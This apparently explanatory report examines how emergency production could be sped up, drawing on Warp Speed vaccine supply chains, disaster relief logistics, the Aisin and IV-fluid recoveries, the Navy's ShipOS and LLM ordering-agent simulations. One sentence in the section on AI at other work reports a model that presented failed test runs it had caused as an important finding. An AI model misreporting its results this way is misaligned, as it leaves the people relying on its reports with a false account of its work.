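AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi kept their priority ratings until June 2021, although American regulators had not authorised their vaccines. Backing six candidates protected the country against failed trials, but it also spread scarce bags and filters over more plants that depended on the same suppliers.

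Paying those suppliers to expand would have dealt with the shortage more directly, and the government did some of this. It paid for more glass vials, syringes and needles, and in October 2020 it gave $32 million to Cytiva, a major supplier of bioreactors and cell-growth materials. That was less than 0.2% of the $18 billion committed to the six vaccines. Bown considers the funding helpful but probably insufficient, and blames a lack of information. Matthew Hepburn, who led vaccine development for the Defense Department, told American Affairs that the staff were "obsessed" with mapping supply chains. But Bown suggests that officials may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until the company's rated contract in December.

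In the next pandemic, the government could require a full list of materials and suppliers with every early contract, then pay the most overstretched suppliers to expand immediately. Some of that money would be wasted, as some was on vaccine plants. But an extra production line for bags or filters could serve several vaccines, so it would be useful even if most candidates failed.

### Luck and earlier research

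The money also bought speed because much of the science already existed. A government that spent just as much against the same virus in 2005 could have waited far longer for a vaccine. That year, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way to alter mRNA that made it more useful in medicine. The American military's research agency, DARPA, began work on mRNA vaccines in 2010 and gave Moderna $25 million in 2013. Researchers studying two related coronaviruses had already identified the spike protein as a good target. King describes the final advance in delivering mRNA to cells as "just in time" for the pandemic.

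Operation Warp Speed also benefited from luck. Both mRNA vaccines turned out to be about 95 percent effective. "We got very lucky with mRNA," the infectious disease specialist Michael Callahan told American Affairs. The virus was also so widespread that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

Without the mRNA vaccines, the United States would have had few doses in the spring of 2021. Regulators authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 27 February, but its American drug substance came from Emergent's Bayview plant, which also made AstraZeneca's. When contamination closed the plant, both viral-vector vaccines lost their American source. Novavax and Sanofi were further behind. Operation Warp Speed had spread its risk across companies and types of vaccine, but much less well across plants.

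Other parts of the design don't depend on luck. A government can again sign contracts quickly, promise to buy doses, overlap trials with production and put experienced people in the plants. *Maintaining Warp Speed* (2023) found that industry leaders preferred Warp Speed's central leadership to the usual arrangement, but criticised the programme for being temporary, reactive and specific to Covid-19. A future government would have to rebuild much of it while the next disease was spreading.

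### Which steps AI could have shortened

Using AI to design the mRNA vaccines would have saved almost no time. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, and 343 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the vaccine's authorisation. Even an instant design would have cut that time by less than 1 percent.

Vaccine development has more room to speed up when the virus is unfamiliar. In *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* (2025), Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues at CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemics, estimate that with current practices a vaccine could receive emergency authorisation in 100 days if the virus closely resembles one that researchers have prepared for, but would need at least 200 to 230 days if it doesn't. AI can't make trial volunteers develop immunity sooner, but it might shorten parts of early discovery from months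 to days, according to *The critical role of artificial intelligence and bioinformatics in accelerating peptide-based vaccine discovery* (2026), which also warns that a rapid computer design still needs laboratory and regulatory tests.

More time could have been saved in production. In the autumn of 2020 manufacturers were still testing equipment and making trial batches, so they had little time to build up stocks before authorisation. If they had been one month ahead, the 63.7 million doses released by the end of January would have been ready at New Year. That is about 34 million more than the country had then, enough to give 17 million people two doses.

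Finding shortages earlier might have provided part of that month. A vaccine manufacturer may rely on several hundred suppliers, and about 70 percent of its specialised equipment tends to be custom-made, according to *Resilience in the Vaccine Supply Chain* (2025). In June 2020, AI with access to every company's list of materials could have estimated how many bags and filters the companies would need from each shared supplier by winter. Companies would have had to provide the lists, and officials would have had to act on the forecast promptly, because a warning in November would have come too late for a supplier to build much.

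AI that guided new workers and helped inspectors notice missed steps might also have reduced contamination, though Bayview's managers ignored the warnings they already had. Kim and colleagues suggest using computer models to predict how long a new vaccine will keep, so that regulators don't have to wait for as much storage data. Neither approach would have fixed shortages of supplies such as bioreactor bags.

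### What a future trial would have to show

A convincing trial of an AI planner would have to continue until plants had produced large numbers of vials fit for release, because designing a vaccine quickly or making a small pilot batch would not test most of what went wrong in 2020. Kim and colleagues list a "live fire drill" among the preparations they recommend for manufacturing sites. A government could keep the design of a test vaccine secret until the drill begins, then ask two similar groups of plants to make it, one with an AI planner and the other with its usual methods. The organisers would record the time to the first good vial, weekly output after that and the share of batches that failed. At least one drill should use a protein or viral-vector vaccine, because success with mRNA might not carry over to products that need living cells.

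The effect of early money should be tested separately. The government could pay some suppliers of bags and filters to expand, offer similar suppliers only rated orders, and compare how much capacity each group adds within a year. Several vaccine programmes should order from these suppliers at the same time. If only one took part, it could look fast because nobody else needed the same bags.

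## Whether goods reach the people who need them: lessons from disasters

Extra production helps only if somebody can deliver it. Suppose factories make 100 crates of medicine a day, the open roads can carry 60 and local volunteers can hand out 30. Patients get 30 crates, and a new factory or faster planning of production would only add to the undelivered crates. Operation Warp Speed could mostly rely on working roads, phones and pharmacies, but an earthquake or a war can destroy these and damage factories, which engineers then have to repair before anyone can expand them. If delivery, information and repair run short before production does, reserve plants, converted factories and AI-directed production are all less useful than they seem.

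### How disaster logistics differs from commercial logistics

Unlike a supermarket chain, relief workers often don't know roughly what will be needed next week, lack working roads for their trucks, and receive goods they didn't order. *On the Unique Features of Humanitarian Logistics* (Holguín-Veras, Jaller and colleagues, 2012) describes logistics as a social process as well as a technical one, because it depends on a network of people as much as on trucks and phones.

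Holguín-Veras, Jaller and Wachtendorf (2013) distinguish disasters from catastrophes. After a disaster, enough local leaders, firms and supplies survive to begin the response, and outside help adds to it. After a catastrophe, nearly everything has to come from outside. The tornado that hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 killed about 160 people in a city of 50,000, and trucks could still enter by several routes. The tsunami that hit Japan's Tohoku region that year killed 1,205 of the 19,170 residents of the town of Minami Sanriku and destroyed most local supplies.

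Most of the work of delivering disaster relief happens in the last few miles. Holguín-Veras estimates in *The Top Ten Lessons From Large Disasters and Catastrophes* the labour needed to bring 30 tonnes of supplies to survivors of the 2010 earthquake in Port-au-Prince, Haiti. Driving one large truck from the Dominican Republic took 22 staff-hours, including loading. Moving the cargo to six distribution points in smaller trucks took 276 staff-hours. Unloading it there, dividing it into rations and handing them out took 1,320, or more than 80 percent of the total. The whole city needed at least 20,000 volunteers, about as many people as an American army division, which takes three to four weeks to deploy.

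Foreign agencies could not supply that many people, and the earthquake had cut the agencies off from the local leaders who might have found those people. Aid piled up at the port and airport, and even the United Nations could not find trucks. The crisis eased after two weeks, when the UN made a register of local truckers. Catholic and evangelical churches did much better because they already had buildings, leaders and volunteers across the area.

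In Tohoku, the Japanese government was occupied with the nuclear accident at Fukushima and started distributing supplies almost a week late. It turned down several companies that offered to help, saying they would have no fuel for the return trip, although the military could have brought fuel. Commercial suppliers had also stopped deliveries until they could assess conditions. A few food and retail companies eventually sent hundreds of trucks on their own initiative. Japan had food and trucks, so more factories would not have helped.

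### Goods that nobody requested

Unrequested goods make delivery harder. Holguín-Veras and colleagues roughly estimate that only 5 to 15 percent of the cargo reaching a disaster site is urgently needed, another 25 to 35 percent may be useful later, and 50 to 70 percent is of no practical use. Holguín-Veras and Van Wassenhove (2014) report in *Strategies to Manage Material Convergence to Disaster Sites* that donors sent ten containers of refrigerators to Haiti, where there was no power to run them. At one distribution centre in Tohoku, a third of the staff were handling clothing.

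Suppose 200 trucks reach a border crossing each day. Twenty carry urgent supplies, 60 carry goods for later and 120 carry goods nobody can use. Inspectors can clear only 100 trucks a day and take them in order of arrival, so about 10 urgent loads get through. If factories doubled the urgent supplies, about 18 of the 40 urgent loads would get through. If police instead turned back the useless trucks before the crossing, all 20 original urgent loads would get through. Doing both would let through all 40.

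People and firms near a disaster who expect shortages can rush to buy food, fuel and generators, which removes the supplies closest to the survivors. Holguín-Veras and colleagues recommend arranging rationing with shops beforehand. A forecasting program that counted these purchases as real need would overestimate the shortage.

### How Toyota's suppliers replaced a burnt-out factory

On 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines at Aisin Seiki that made nearly all of Toyota's proportioning valves, which control the pressure on a car's rear brakes. The plant had made 32,500 valves a day, and only two or three days' supply was in stock. Replacing the special machinery could have taken months. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) draws on interviews, held less than two months after the fire, with managers at six of the companies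 involved in the recovery.

Aisin set up an emergency unit while the fire was still burning. The next day it began faxing drawings to firms that had offered or agreed to help. Sixty-two firms responded, and about 70 eventually made valves, including one that normally made sewing machines. Some 150 others helped indirectly, for example by finding machine tools. Most of the producers had never made these valves. They also lacked Aisin's special machines, so they used general-purpose computer-controlled ones, which were slower and needed more labour.

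Each firm worked out its own method, partly because Aisin's engineers did not know how to make the valves on ordinary machines. Denso, a large parts maker, moved some of its usual work to other firms and freed about 40 machines. Kayaba, another parts maker, passed its share to three small suppliers, one with six employees, who made their own drills. Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, finished the first acceptable valve on Monday and began volume production on Tuesday.

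Toyota's assembly plants closed almost completely for two days and began to reopen on Thursday. By 10 February they were all running again. A week later they were making the planned 15,500 vehicles a day, although Aisin itself was making less than a tenth of the valves.

The firms worked out for themselves how to make the valves, but the recovery still needed some central direction. Aisin decided which types to make first, approved each firm's first sample, and did the final assembly and inspection. It also held meetings where firms shared solutions. When Denso rewrote the drawings for general-purpose machines, Aisin passed the new version on. Firms could try many methods at once because Aisin's checks kept faulty brake parts out of cars.

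The firms also had good reasons to cooperate. Suppliers were losing money while Toyota's plants were closed, and they might have lost later orders if they had refused to help. They started work without agreeing on payment. Aisin later covered their direct costs, and Toyota paid its main suppliers more than 15 billion yen in all. Few governments could count on such trust among firms that had never worked together. The fire also left the region's roads, power and other factories intact, whereas a war or an earthquake might damage them.

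### Why intravenous fluids took much longer

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and caused a shortage of saline, the sterile salt water that hospitals use to treat dehydration and deliver drugs. The island made about half of America's saline, according to *Disruption of normal saline supply chain due to a disaster* (Hussain, Pickle and colleagues, 2026). The shortage was worst for the small bags that hospitals use to dilute medicines, because the main manufacturer, Baxter, made its large bags elsewhere.

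Two Pittsburgh hospitals received 1,652 small bags for their operating rooms in October 2017 and none in November. Supply began to recover in March at one hospital and in June at the other. The American drug regulator, the FDA, had allowed imports within weeks of the hurricane, and Baxter's *A Global Response to Hurricane Maria* lists plants in seven countries that shipped millions of units. The Puerto Rican factories also needed electricity, and Reuters reported in January 2018 that all three of Baxter's small-bag plants were back on the commercial grid and that supplies were beginning to improve.

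Hurricane Helene caused a larger shortage in late September 2024, when it flooded Baxter's plant at North Cove, North Carolina. The plant made about 60 percent of America's intravenous fluids and produced 1.5 million bags a day, including dialysis fluids. The table compares its recovery with Aisin's.

| Milestone | Aisin valves | Fluids after Helene |
|---|---|---|
| First replacement goods from elsewhere | 3 days | About 3 weeks |
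| Damaged manufacturer back to normal output | About 8 weeks | About 20 weeks |
| Customers back to normal supply | About 2 weeks | About 32 weeks for nearly all products |

Baxter took about two and a half times as long as Aisin to restore its own production, but its customers waited about 16 times as long for normal supplies. The two cases therefore differed more in how quickly other factories could fill the gap. A neighbouring machine shop could make a brake valve, which Aisin could then inspect. Baxter's fluids need sterile production lines, and a hospital can't check a bag for contamination before using it.

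The best substitutes were factories abroad that already made the fluids. By 24 October the FDA had authorised temporary imports from seven Baxter plants, as well as the plants in Mexico and Spain it had approved before the storm, according to the American Hospital Association's *Baxter Provides Updates on Efforts to Increase Access* (2024). Axios' *Imported IV fluid hits U.S. as shortages continue* (2024) reported that the first imports had arrived on 19 October and hospitals had 50 percent more fluid available than just after the storm.

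IV fluids are heavy, which limits how much relief imports can bring. Fierce Healthcare's *Baxter International releases first IV solutions manufactured at hurricane-hit NC facility* put planned imports at nearly 18,000 tons by the end of 2024. That equals 11 or 12 days of North Cove's normal output if the bags averaged one litre, or a little over three weeks if they averaged half a litre. Either amount is much less than the plant lost that autumn.

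Using less fluid helped sooner. In October, Baxter limited American customers to 60 percent of their usual supply. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines a Utah hospital that removed automatic fluid orders, encouraged patients to drink and tracked its stock on a live dashboard. Use fell from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5, or 64 percent of the earlier level, so the hospital could almost have managed on Baxter's ration. Deaths did not change significantly, but the odds of kidney injury rose by about 10 percent. The study compares one hospital before and after the changes, so other causes may have contributed to either result.

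Baxter's plant returned to its old output in February 2025, but the company had to refill its stocks before it could lift rationing for nearly all products in May. The FDA declared the saline shortage over in August. *A Statement from FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, M.D., M.P.H* gives some of the credit to imports and faster regulatory reviews. Saline had been scarce before Helene, so the storm does not account for the whole delay.

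Governments could save some of this time by deciding before a disaster which foreign approvals they will accept. The OECD recommends such rules and notes that Canada admitted an anaesthetic during Covid-19 because the European Union had already approved it. The rules should include checks, since the Netherlands and the United States had to recall some masks they had approved in a hurry. A second domestic plant would help more than import rules if other countries needed their own fluids at the same time.

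### Power transformers and the queue for repairs

Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel through the grid, are among the slowest goods to replace. *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, an article by 赵 on a Chinese financial news site, cites an industry survey from the second quarter of 2025 that found an average wait in the United States of 128 weeks for a standard power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The country imports about 80 percent of its large transformers and has only one producer of the special steel for their cores.

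Waits do not seem to have shortened much since. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported in November that an order could take more than three years. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, cites estimates of up to four years for high-capacity units. Demand for the transformers that connect power stations rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025. Manufacturers are spending nearly $2 billion on new North American capacity, but most of it will not open until about 2028.

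Data centres, including those built for AI, are part of the reason. According to a Johns Hopkins University study reported in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026), they could account for up to two thirds of the gap between supply and demand. A trade disruption could raise the shortfall to 25 percent. The study's lead author, Yury Dvorkin, is cited in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) as saying that utilities have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for speed. So data centres probably lengthen the wait for everyone else, but these forecasts don't include an estimate of the delay in weeks. Ageing equipment and the wider use of electricity also add to demand.

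A utility that loses a transformer in a storm can't wait two and a half years for a new one. A priority rating could move its order ahead of a data centre's, but the factory would still need time and steel to build the transformer. The country therefore needs to order spare transformers years before an emergency and keep them in storage. Without spares, a reserve vaccine plant in the affected area might have staff and materials but no power.

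### What AI has done in relief work

AI has been useful for finding damage. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a model that judged damage to buildings from drone pictures after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Drone teams at recent disasters had collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than they could reasonably send or study at the scene. A faster model makes up for the shortage of experts, but the pictures still have to reach it, so it may need to run on a computer the drone team carries.

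AI can also help decide who should receive aid. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on mobile-phone records to choose poor people for emergency cash payments. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, found that this method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It wrongly left out 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have. Phone records would be less reliable after an earthquake that destroyed phone masts, because the people most in need might be missing from the data.

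Both evaluations concern information, and neither measured whether goods arrived sooner. Better routes would have saved little labour in Haiti, because driving took only 48 of the 1,618 staff-hours in Holguín-Veras's estimate. Software that halved driving time would have cut the total by about 1.5 percent. Better routes could matter more if trucks or fuel were scarce, or if they led drivers to survivors nobody had reached.

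AI might have saved more time by matching aid agencies with truckers, but it would have needed the register that the UN took two weeks to make. Factories can lack information too. *Advancing Resilience in the U.S. Health Care Supply Chain*, Desai's report for a manufacturers' association, found that firms new to medical goods struggled in 2020 to learn which products were needed most. Massachusetts set up a team to advise them on products, rules and testing. Two firms that had switched products received orders within 30 days of the state's declaration of emergency, and 50 firms had made 12 million protective items with the team's help by December. AI could probably give much of that advice within minutes if hospitals reported their needs and regulators kept their rules up to date.

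### When local improvisation works better

Local people tend to do better than a central planner when they know things the planner doesn't and when someone can easily catch their mistakes. For example, churches in Haiti knew who lived nearby, and Toyota's suppliers knew their own machines. Improvisation is riskier when mistakes are hard to see. During the saline shortage of 2017, anaesthetists in Pittsburgh mixed some drugs themselves, which increased the risk of wrong doses and contamination. The hospital pharmacy reduced that risk by preparing standard mixtures.

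Central direction is more useful when local groups compete for the same supplies or lack the authority to solve a problem. A hospital can't authorise imports, for example, and a village can't keep useless trucks away from an airport. *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* describes how Baxter divided its fluids after Hurricane Helene according to hospitals' past orders and medical need. Using past orders discourages hoarding, but it can give too little to a hospital whose patient numbers have just risen. AI could improve the allocation if hospitals reported their patient numbers and stocks every day, although some would have a reason to exaggerate their need.

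AI might also make local groups less dependent on a centre. A small workshop with a good AI model could adapt Aisin's drawings to its own machines without waiting for Denso's engineers. A government could test this with a drill like the one for vaccine plants. It would give two similar groups of workshops the drawings for an unfamiliar part, but give only one group the AI.

A test for relief work should measure what households receive. In a large exercise, organisers could randomly choose which districts use an AI planner, then record how long supplies take to get from the airport to people's homes. Surveyors would go door to door to count the households the deliveries missed, because those households may also be missing from the planner's data. For part of the exercise, organisers should switch off the mobile network and send trucks full of unrequested goods. If the districts using AI no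 longer do better once the network is down, relief agencies will still need printed lists of local truckers, churches and clinics, and people who have practised using them.

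## Which limits AI has removed so far

A government that wants AI to speed up emergency production in 2027 needs to know which delays AI can already shorten. Delays can come from design, planning, skilled labour, inputs, equipment, construction and approval. The table gives a recent AI result for each, mostly from American shipbuilding, where the Navy is paying for AI because it cannot get submarines fast enough.

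| Limit | Recent result | Who reported it | Gain from AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The Navy is exploring AI-assisted design for a submarine it may start buying in 2040 | Trade press | None measured |
| Planning | One submarine scheduling task fell from 160 hours to under 10 minutes | The buyer | Very large |
| Skilled labour | AI matched paid freelancers on 15.8% of computer-based projects | Outside testers | Some office work |
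| Inputs | A contract aims to cut one valve's delivery from 12 months to 10 | The buyer | A target only |
| Equipment | 3D printing cut another valve's lead time by 70% | The supplier, through the Navy | None, because the gain came from printing |
| Construction | Anduril plans a new shipyard for submarine parts | News agency | None measured |
| Approval | Material reviews at one shipyard fell from weeks to under an hour | The buyer | Large, for one kind of check |

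### A schedule in ten minutes

The U.S. Navy's main project is the Shipbuilding Operating System (ShipOS), which uses AI software from Palantir. The Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) explains that ShipOS combines data from shipyards' planning systems and old databases to find bottlenecks. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) quotes a Palantir manager who wants it to show officials the status of each hull, which supplies are coming and what would speed up a late piece. People still make the decisions, so AI directs the work only to a fairly low degree.

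At Electric Boat, one of the two companies that build American nuclear submarines, an AI pilot project cut the time needed to plan a submarine's schedule from 160 hours to under 10 minutes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard cut its material reviews from weeks to under an hour. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* also reports that trials at Electric Boat and Newport News, the other submarine yard, saved hundreds of hours of labour. All these figures come from the Navy, which is the buyer and was announcing a $448 million investment. It did not say how often the yards do these tasks or how good the new schedules were.

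The Portsmouth result may matter more than the better-known one. While a planner spends 160 hours, or four weeks of desk work, on a new schedule, welders can keep working to the old one. But if a part waits weeks for a review, the crew that should be fitting it may have to wait too.

The target for parts is much more modest. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production*, Palantir's pay depends heavily on results, such as cutting the delivery time of a particular valve by one sixth, from 12 months to 10.

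### Why a 960-fold gain can shrink to a tenth

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how such a large gain in one step can make so little difference overall:

Overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that a step takes, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. If planning takes a tenth of the 12 months needed to deliver a valve, and AI makes it 960 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.9 + 0.1/960), or about 1.11. The valve then arrives after 10.8 months. Making the planning instantaneous would save only about another hour.

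Faster planning alone could meet the 10-month target only if planning originally took up at least a sixth of the total time. If it took up only a tenth, casting, machining, testing and shipping would also have to become about 7 percent faster.

By the same arithmetic, a factory would save very little time by skipping human checks. If planners spent eight hours checking each AI schedule, the speed-up in planning would drop from 960-fold to about 20-fold, but the valve would arrive only about two days later.

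Amdahl's law assumes that steps follow one another and that speeding up one leaves the others unchanged. If planners work while a foundry is casting the metal, faster planning may save no time overall. Faster planning could also save more time than the law predicts if it speeds up construction too. For example, a shipyard that can redo its schedule every morning might move welders to another job as soon as a pipe is late. This saving in construction time is probably the best argument for ShipOS, but the pilot figures do not measure it.

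A supplier can also shorten the wait without raising output. Suppose it finishes 10 valves a month, and faster paperwork after machining cuts the wait from 12 months to 10. Twenty valves reach the shipyard early, but after that the supplier still delivers 10 a month. Raising output to 15 would take more machines or longer working hours. In an emergency, the faster paperwork would bring the first extra valves sooner, but production wouldn't grow any faster.

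### Whether submarines arrive sooner

There is no sign yet that American submarines are being built faster. Shipyards were completing about 1.85 Virginia-class attack submarines a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to a Navy admiral cited by UK Defence Journal. The Congressional Research Service puts the rate since 2022 at 1.1 to 1.2 a year, although the Navy has generally ordered two a year. In mid-2026, 19FortyFive still gave the rate as about 1.2. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Is United States submarine production speeding up?* compares a decade of delivery dates in the Navy's budget documents and concludes that it is not.

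It is too early to blame ShipOS for this. A submarine takes years to build, so yards had done most of the work on the boats due in 2026 before the software arrived. A single year's delivery count can also mislead. USNI News' *General Dynamics Electric Boat Delivers Attack Sub Idaho to U.S. Navy* (2025) reports that the Navy received two attack submarines in 2025, the second six days after it announced ShipOS.

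Some shipyard work has become faster, but there is little reason to credit ShipOS. HII, which owns Newport News, told Congress that throughput at its shipyards rose by 14 percent in 2025, and it is aiming for another 15 percent in 2026, according to Seapower's *HII Details Strategy to Increase Shipbuilding Pace for U.S. Navy*. The 14 percent is HII's own figure, and nearly all of the 2025 increase came before the Navy announced ShipOS. Newport News also delivered the bow of the first Columbia-class missile submarine in November 2025, seven months ahead of a recovery plan, but Breaking Defense reported that the whole submarine was due in 2028, a year later than first planned.

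Even a successful ShipOS might not be enough. If each submarine spent a tenth less time in a full yard, the yard could finish about 11 percent more submarines. The rate would rise from 1.2 a year to 1.33, still far short of two.

The Navy's other spending suggests that it does not expect software alone to solve the problem. *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026) reports that Anduril's share includes $3.7 billion for a new shipyard in Maryland. The $6.6 billion joint investment is nearly 15 times the ShipOS budget. The full cost of expanding submarine production is still unclear, and in April 2026 GAO recommended that the Defense Department assess it.

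Any effect of the software should appear in the production of parts before it appears in the production of whole submarines. Neither the Navy nor Palantir appears to have published a more recent delivery time for the valve. *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) said the rollout to more shipyards and suppliers would continue through 2026, so many firms may have used the software for only a few months. The initial contract lasts two years, after which the companies are supposed to pay for the software themselves. If they do, that will be some evidence that it is useful, although a firm might keep it because it saves office work, even if the firm makes no more valves.

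### Printing a part and designing a boat

Metal 3D printing cut the lead time for a different valve, used on Navy destroyers, by 70 percent, from 29 weeks to about nine, according to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships. Printing let the supplier, Marotta, avoid the problems with porous metal and rejected parts that had slowed the usual process.

In percentage terms, the saving is about four times ShipOS's target. But it is the supplier's result for one part, and it doesn't show how many valves the printers could make in a month or how long the first one took to qualify. AI might still help by finding other parts suitable for printing and adapting their drawings, which would be a better use of fast planning than rescheduling a slow process.

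AI-assisted design offers less to a country that already has a working product. Shephard's *US Navy weighs "Super Intelligence" role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* describes the Navy's interest in using AI to design its next attack submarine, which it might start buying in 2040. That work will not speed up delivery of any submarine now under construction. In an emergency, it would be more useful to redesign existing products so that ordinary factories could make them or so that they needed fewer scarce parts.

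### Agents that order the stock

Experiments with AI agents test a harder kind of planning, in which each decision affects later ones. Many use the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next company in the chain. Goods take weeks to arrive, and companies pay for unsold stock and late deliveries. Players tend to forget what they have already ordered and order it again, so a small rise in sales can cause large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

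AI agents can manage supply chains at much lower cost than students. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with more than 100 students in 12 classes. With no special preparation, agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower than the student teams, and agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77 percent lower. With spending limits, shared sales data and better instructions, the best agents cut costs by up to 80 percent.

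Some runs cost far more than the average. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 over 30 runs of the same game, but its worst run cost 8,644. Asking a model for up to 100 answers and taking the most common one did not make its orders more consistent. Giving each agent a fixed budget worked better, and reduced GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25 percent. Further training on the costs of the whole chain also made agents more reliable.

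Students may be too easy a comparison. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared four newer models with a textbook formula and with a rule based on how people played an earlier version of the game. The formula orders just enough each day to bring stock and goods on order back to a fixed level. An importer in the chain relied on a port that a typhoon might close for three days. A week before the expected landfall, every company received a warning of a 50 percent chance of closure. Four days later, an update raised it to 70 percent or lowered it to 30.

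The table gives average costs for the whole chain over 40 simulated days, using the same 10 patterns of customer demand.

| Who placed the orders | Cost with the port open and no warning | Change in expected cost caused by warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula, with a small extra stock at the importer | 593 | −8 |
| Rule based on human players | 1,284 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
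| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

All four models had lower costs than the human-like rule, but none beat the formula. A firm could run the formula in a spreadsheet, so comparing AI only with people can exaggerate what AI adds.

The warnings raised the average cost of every AI-run chain, although the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. After the warning and an update that made a port closure more likely, Opus ordered 47 extra units, while a formula that matched its extra stock to the expected shortage ordered 14. Most of the AI chains also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which drew goods away from the importer, the company that would lose its supply. On average, the warnings did not help any AI chain even when the port did close.

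It might be better for AI to estimate the probability of a supply loss from the warning and for a formula to set the order, which would prevent the AI from placing a panic order. With a 50 percent chance of losing three days' supply at four units a day, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × 4, or six units. Adding about half that amount worked best, because extra stock costs money and the factory could not fill larger orders at once.

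Joo and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and did not train them for the game, so a better-prepared system could do better. They also tested them on only one simulated typhoon. Even so, the results are a warning for governments that plan to send shortage alerts to many firms using similar AI. The agents could hoard even without the panic that sometimes affects people and firms near a disaster.

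*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small AI models in a supply-chain game where a fire stopped production at the supplier for three periods. The models still filled at least 94 percent of customers' demand in every game. But the variance of the supplier's production orders was 13 to 179 times the variance of customer demand. When Amar repeated a game with the same model and demand, this ratio rose from 8 to 134 at one supplier. A single successful drill would therefore be weak evidence of how an AI planner would behave next time.

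Amar also found that 22 of the 288 requests to one model failed in the first round, and that the system treated each failure as a decision to order nothing. A factory should instead repeat its last reasonable order or alert a person.

### How AI does at other work

The difference between a fast schedule and reliable management also appears in general tests of AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. In October the best models met 65 percent of Epoch's standards for its employees. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks requiring judgment. In one experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding. An AI planner could make a similar mistake by treating blank readings from a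 disconnected sensor as evidence that a tank is empty.

Newer models did not close the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard. Work that falls short can still save time if a person can correct it quickly. If a plan would take a person 10 hours to write, but AI drafts it in minutes and someone spends four hours repairing it, the work is done about two and a half times faster.

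AI is improving quickly at completing whole projects. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance jobs that professionals have already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test began. If these gains continue, engineers and clerks could hand more of their emergency work to AI each year. But the index covers only computer work, so it provides little evidence that AI can ease the shortage of welders, machinists and technicians.

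### When the AI boom makes a shortage worse

Building AI uses some of the goods and workers that emergency production needs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world would add about six times as much in 2028 as in 2026. Power demand should grow more slowly, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, but data centres already compete with utilities for transformers. The competition is probably strongest in the United States, where 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone since 2022.

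Data centres also compete with new shipyards and drug plants for electricians, pipefitters and construction crews. A government can order more transformers years in advance, but an electrician can't work on two sites at once. If data centres hire these workers first, an emergency factory may open late even though AI finished the plans for it on time.

Suppose a new parts plant is waiting only for its transformer, and demand from AI data centres adds three months to the wait. The plant will open three months later, even if AI has sped up the planning, because planning was not causing the delay.

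The data-centre boom may also help in the long run by paying for new transformer factories and training more electricians. In an emergency, a government could move equipment and crews from unfinished data centres to essential plants. It would need to know beforehand which transformers would fit, because many are built for a particular site. It would also have to avoid delaying data centres that run the AI those plants depend on.

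### Measuring a real gain

ShipOS is a good opportunity to test whether AI raises output, because the Navy hopes to bring in up to 100 suppliers. The Navy could randomly choose half of those that have not yet started, give them the software a year before the rest, and compare how much each group's output changes. This would separate the software's effect from that of new machines, extra staff and the many other investments under way.

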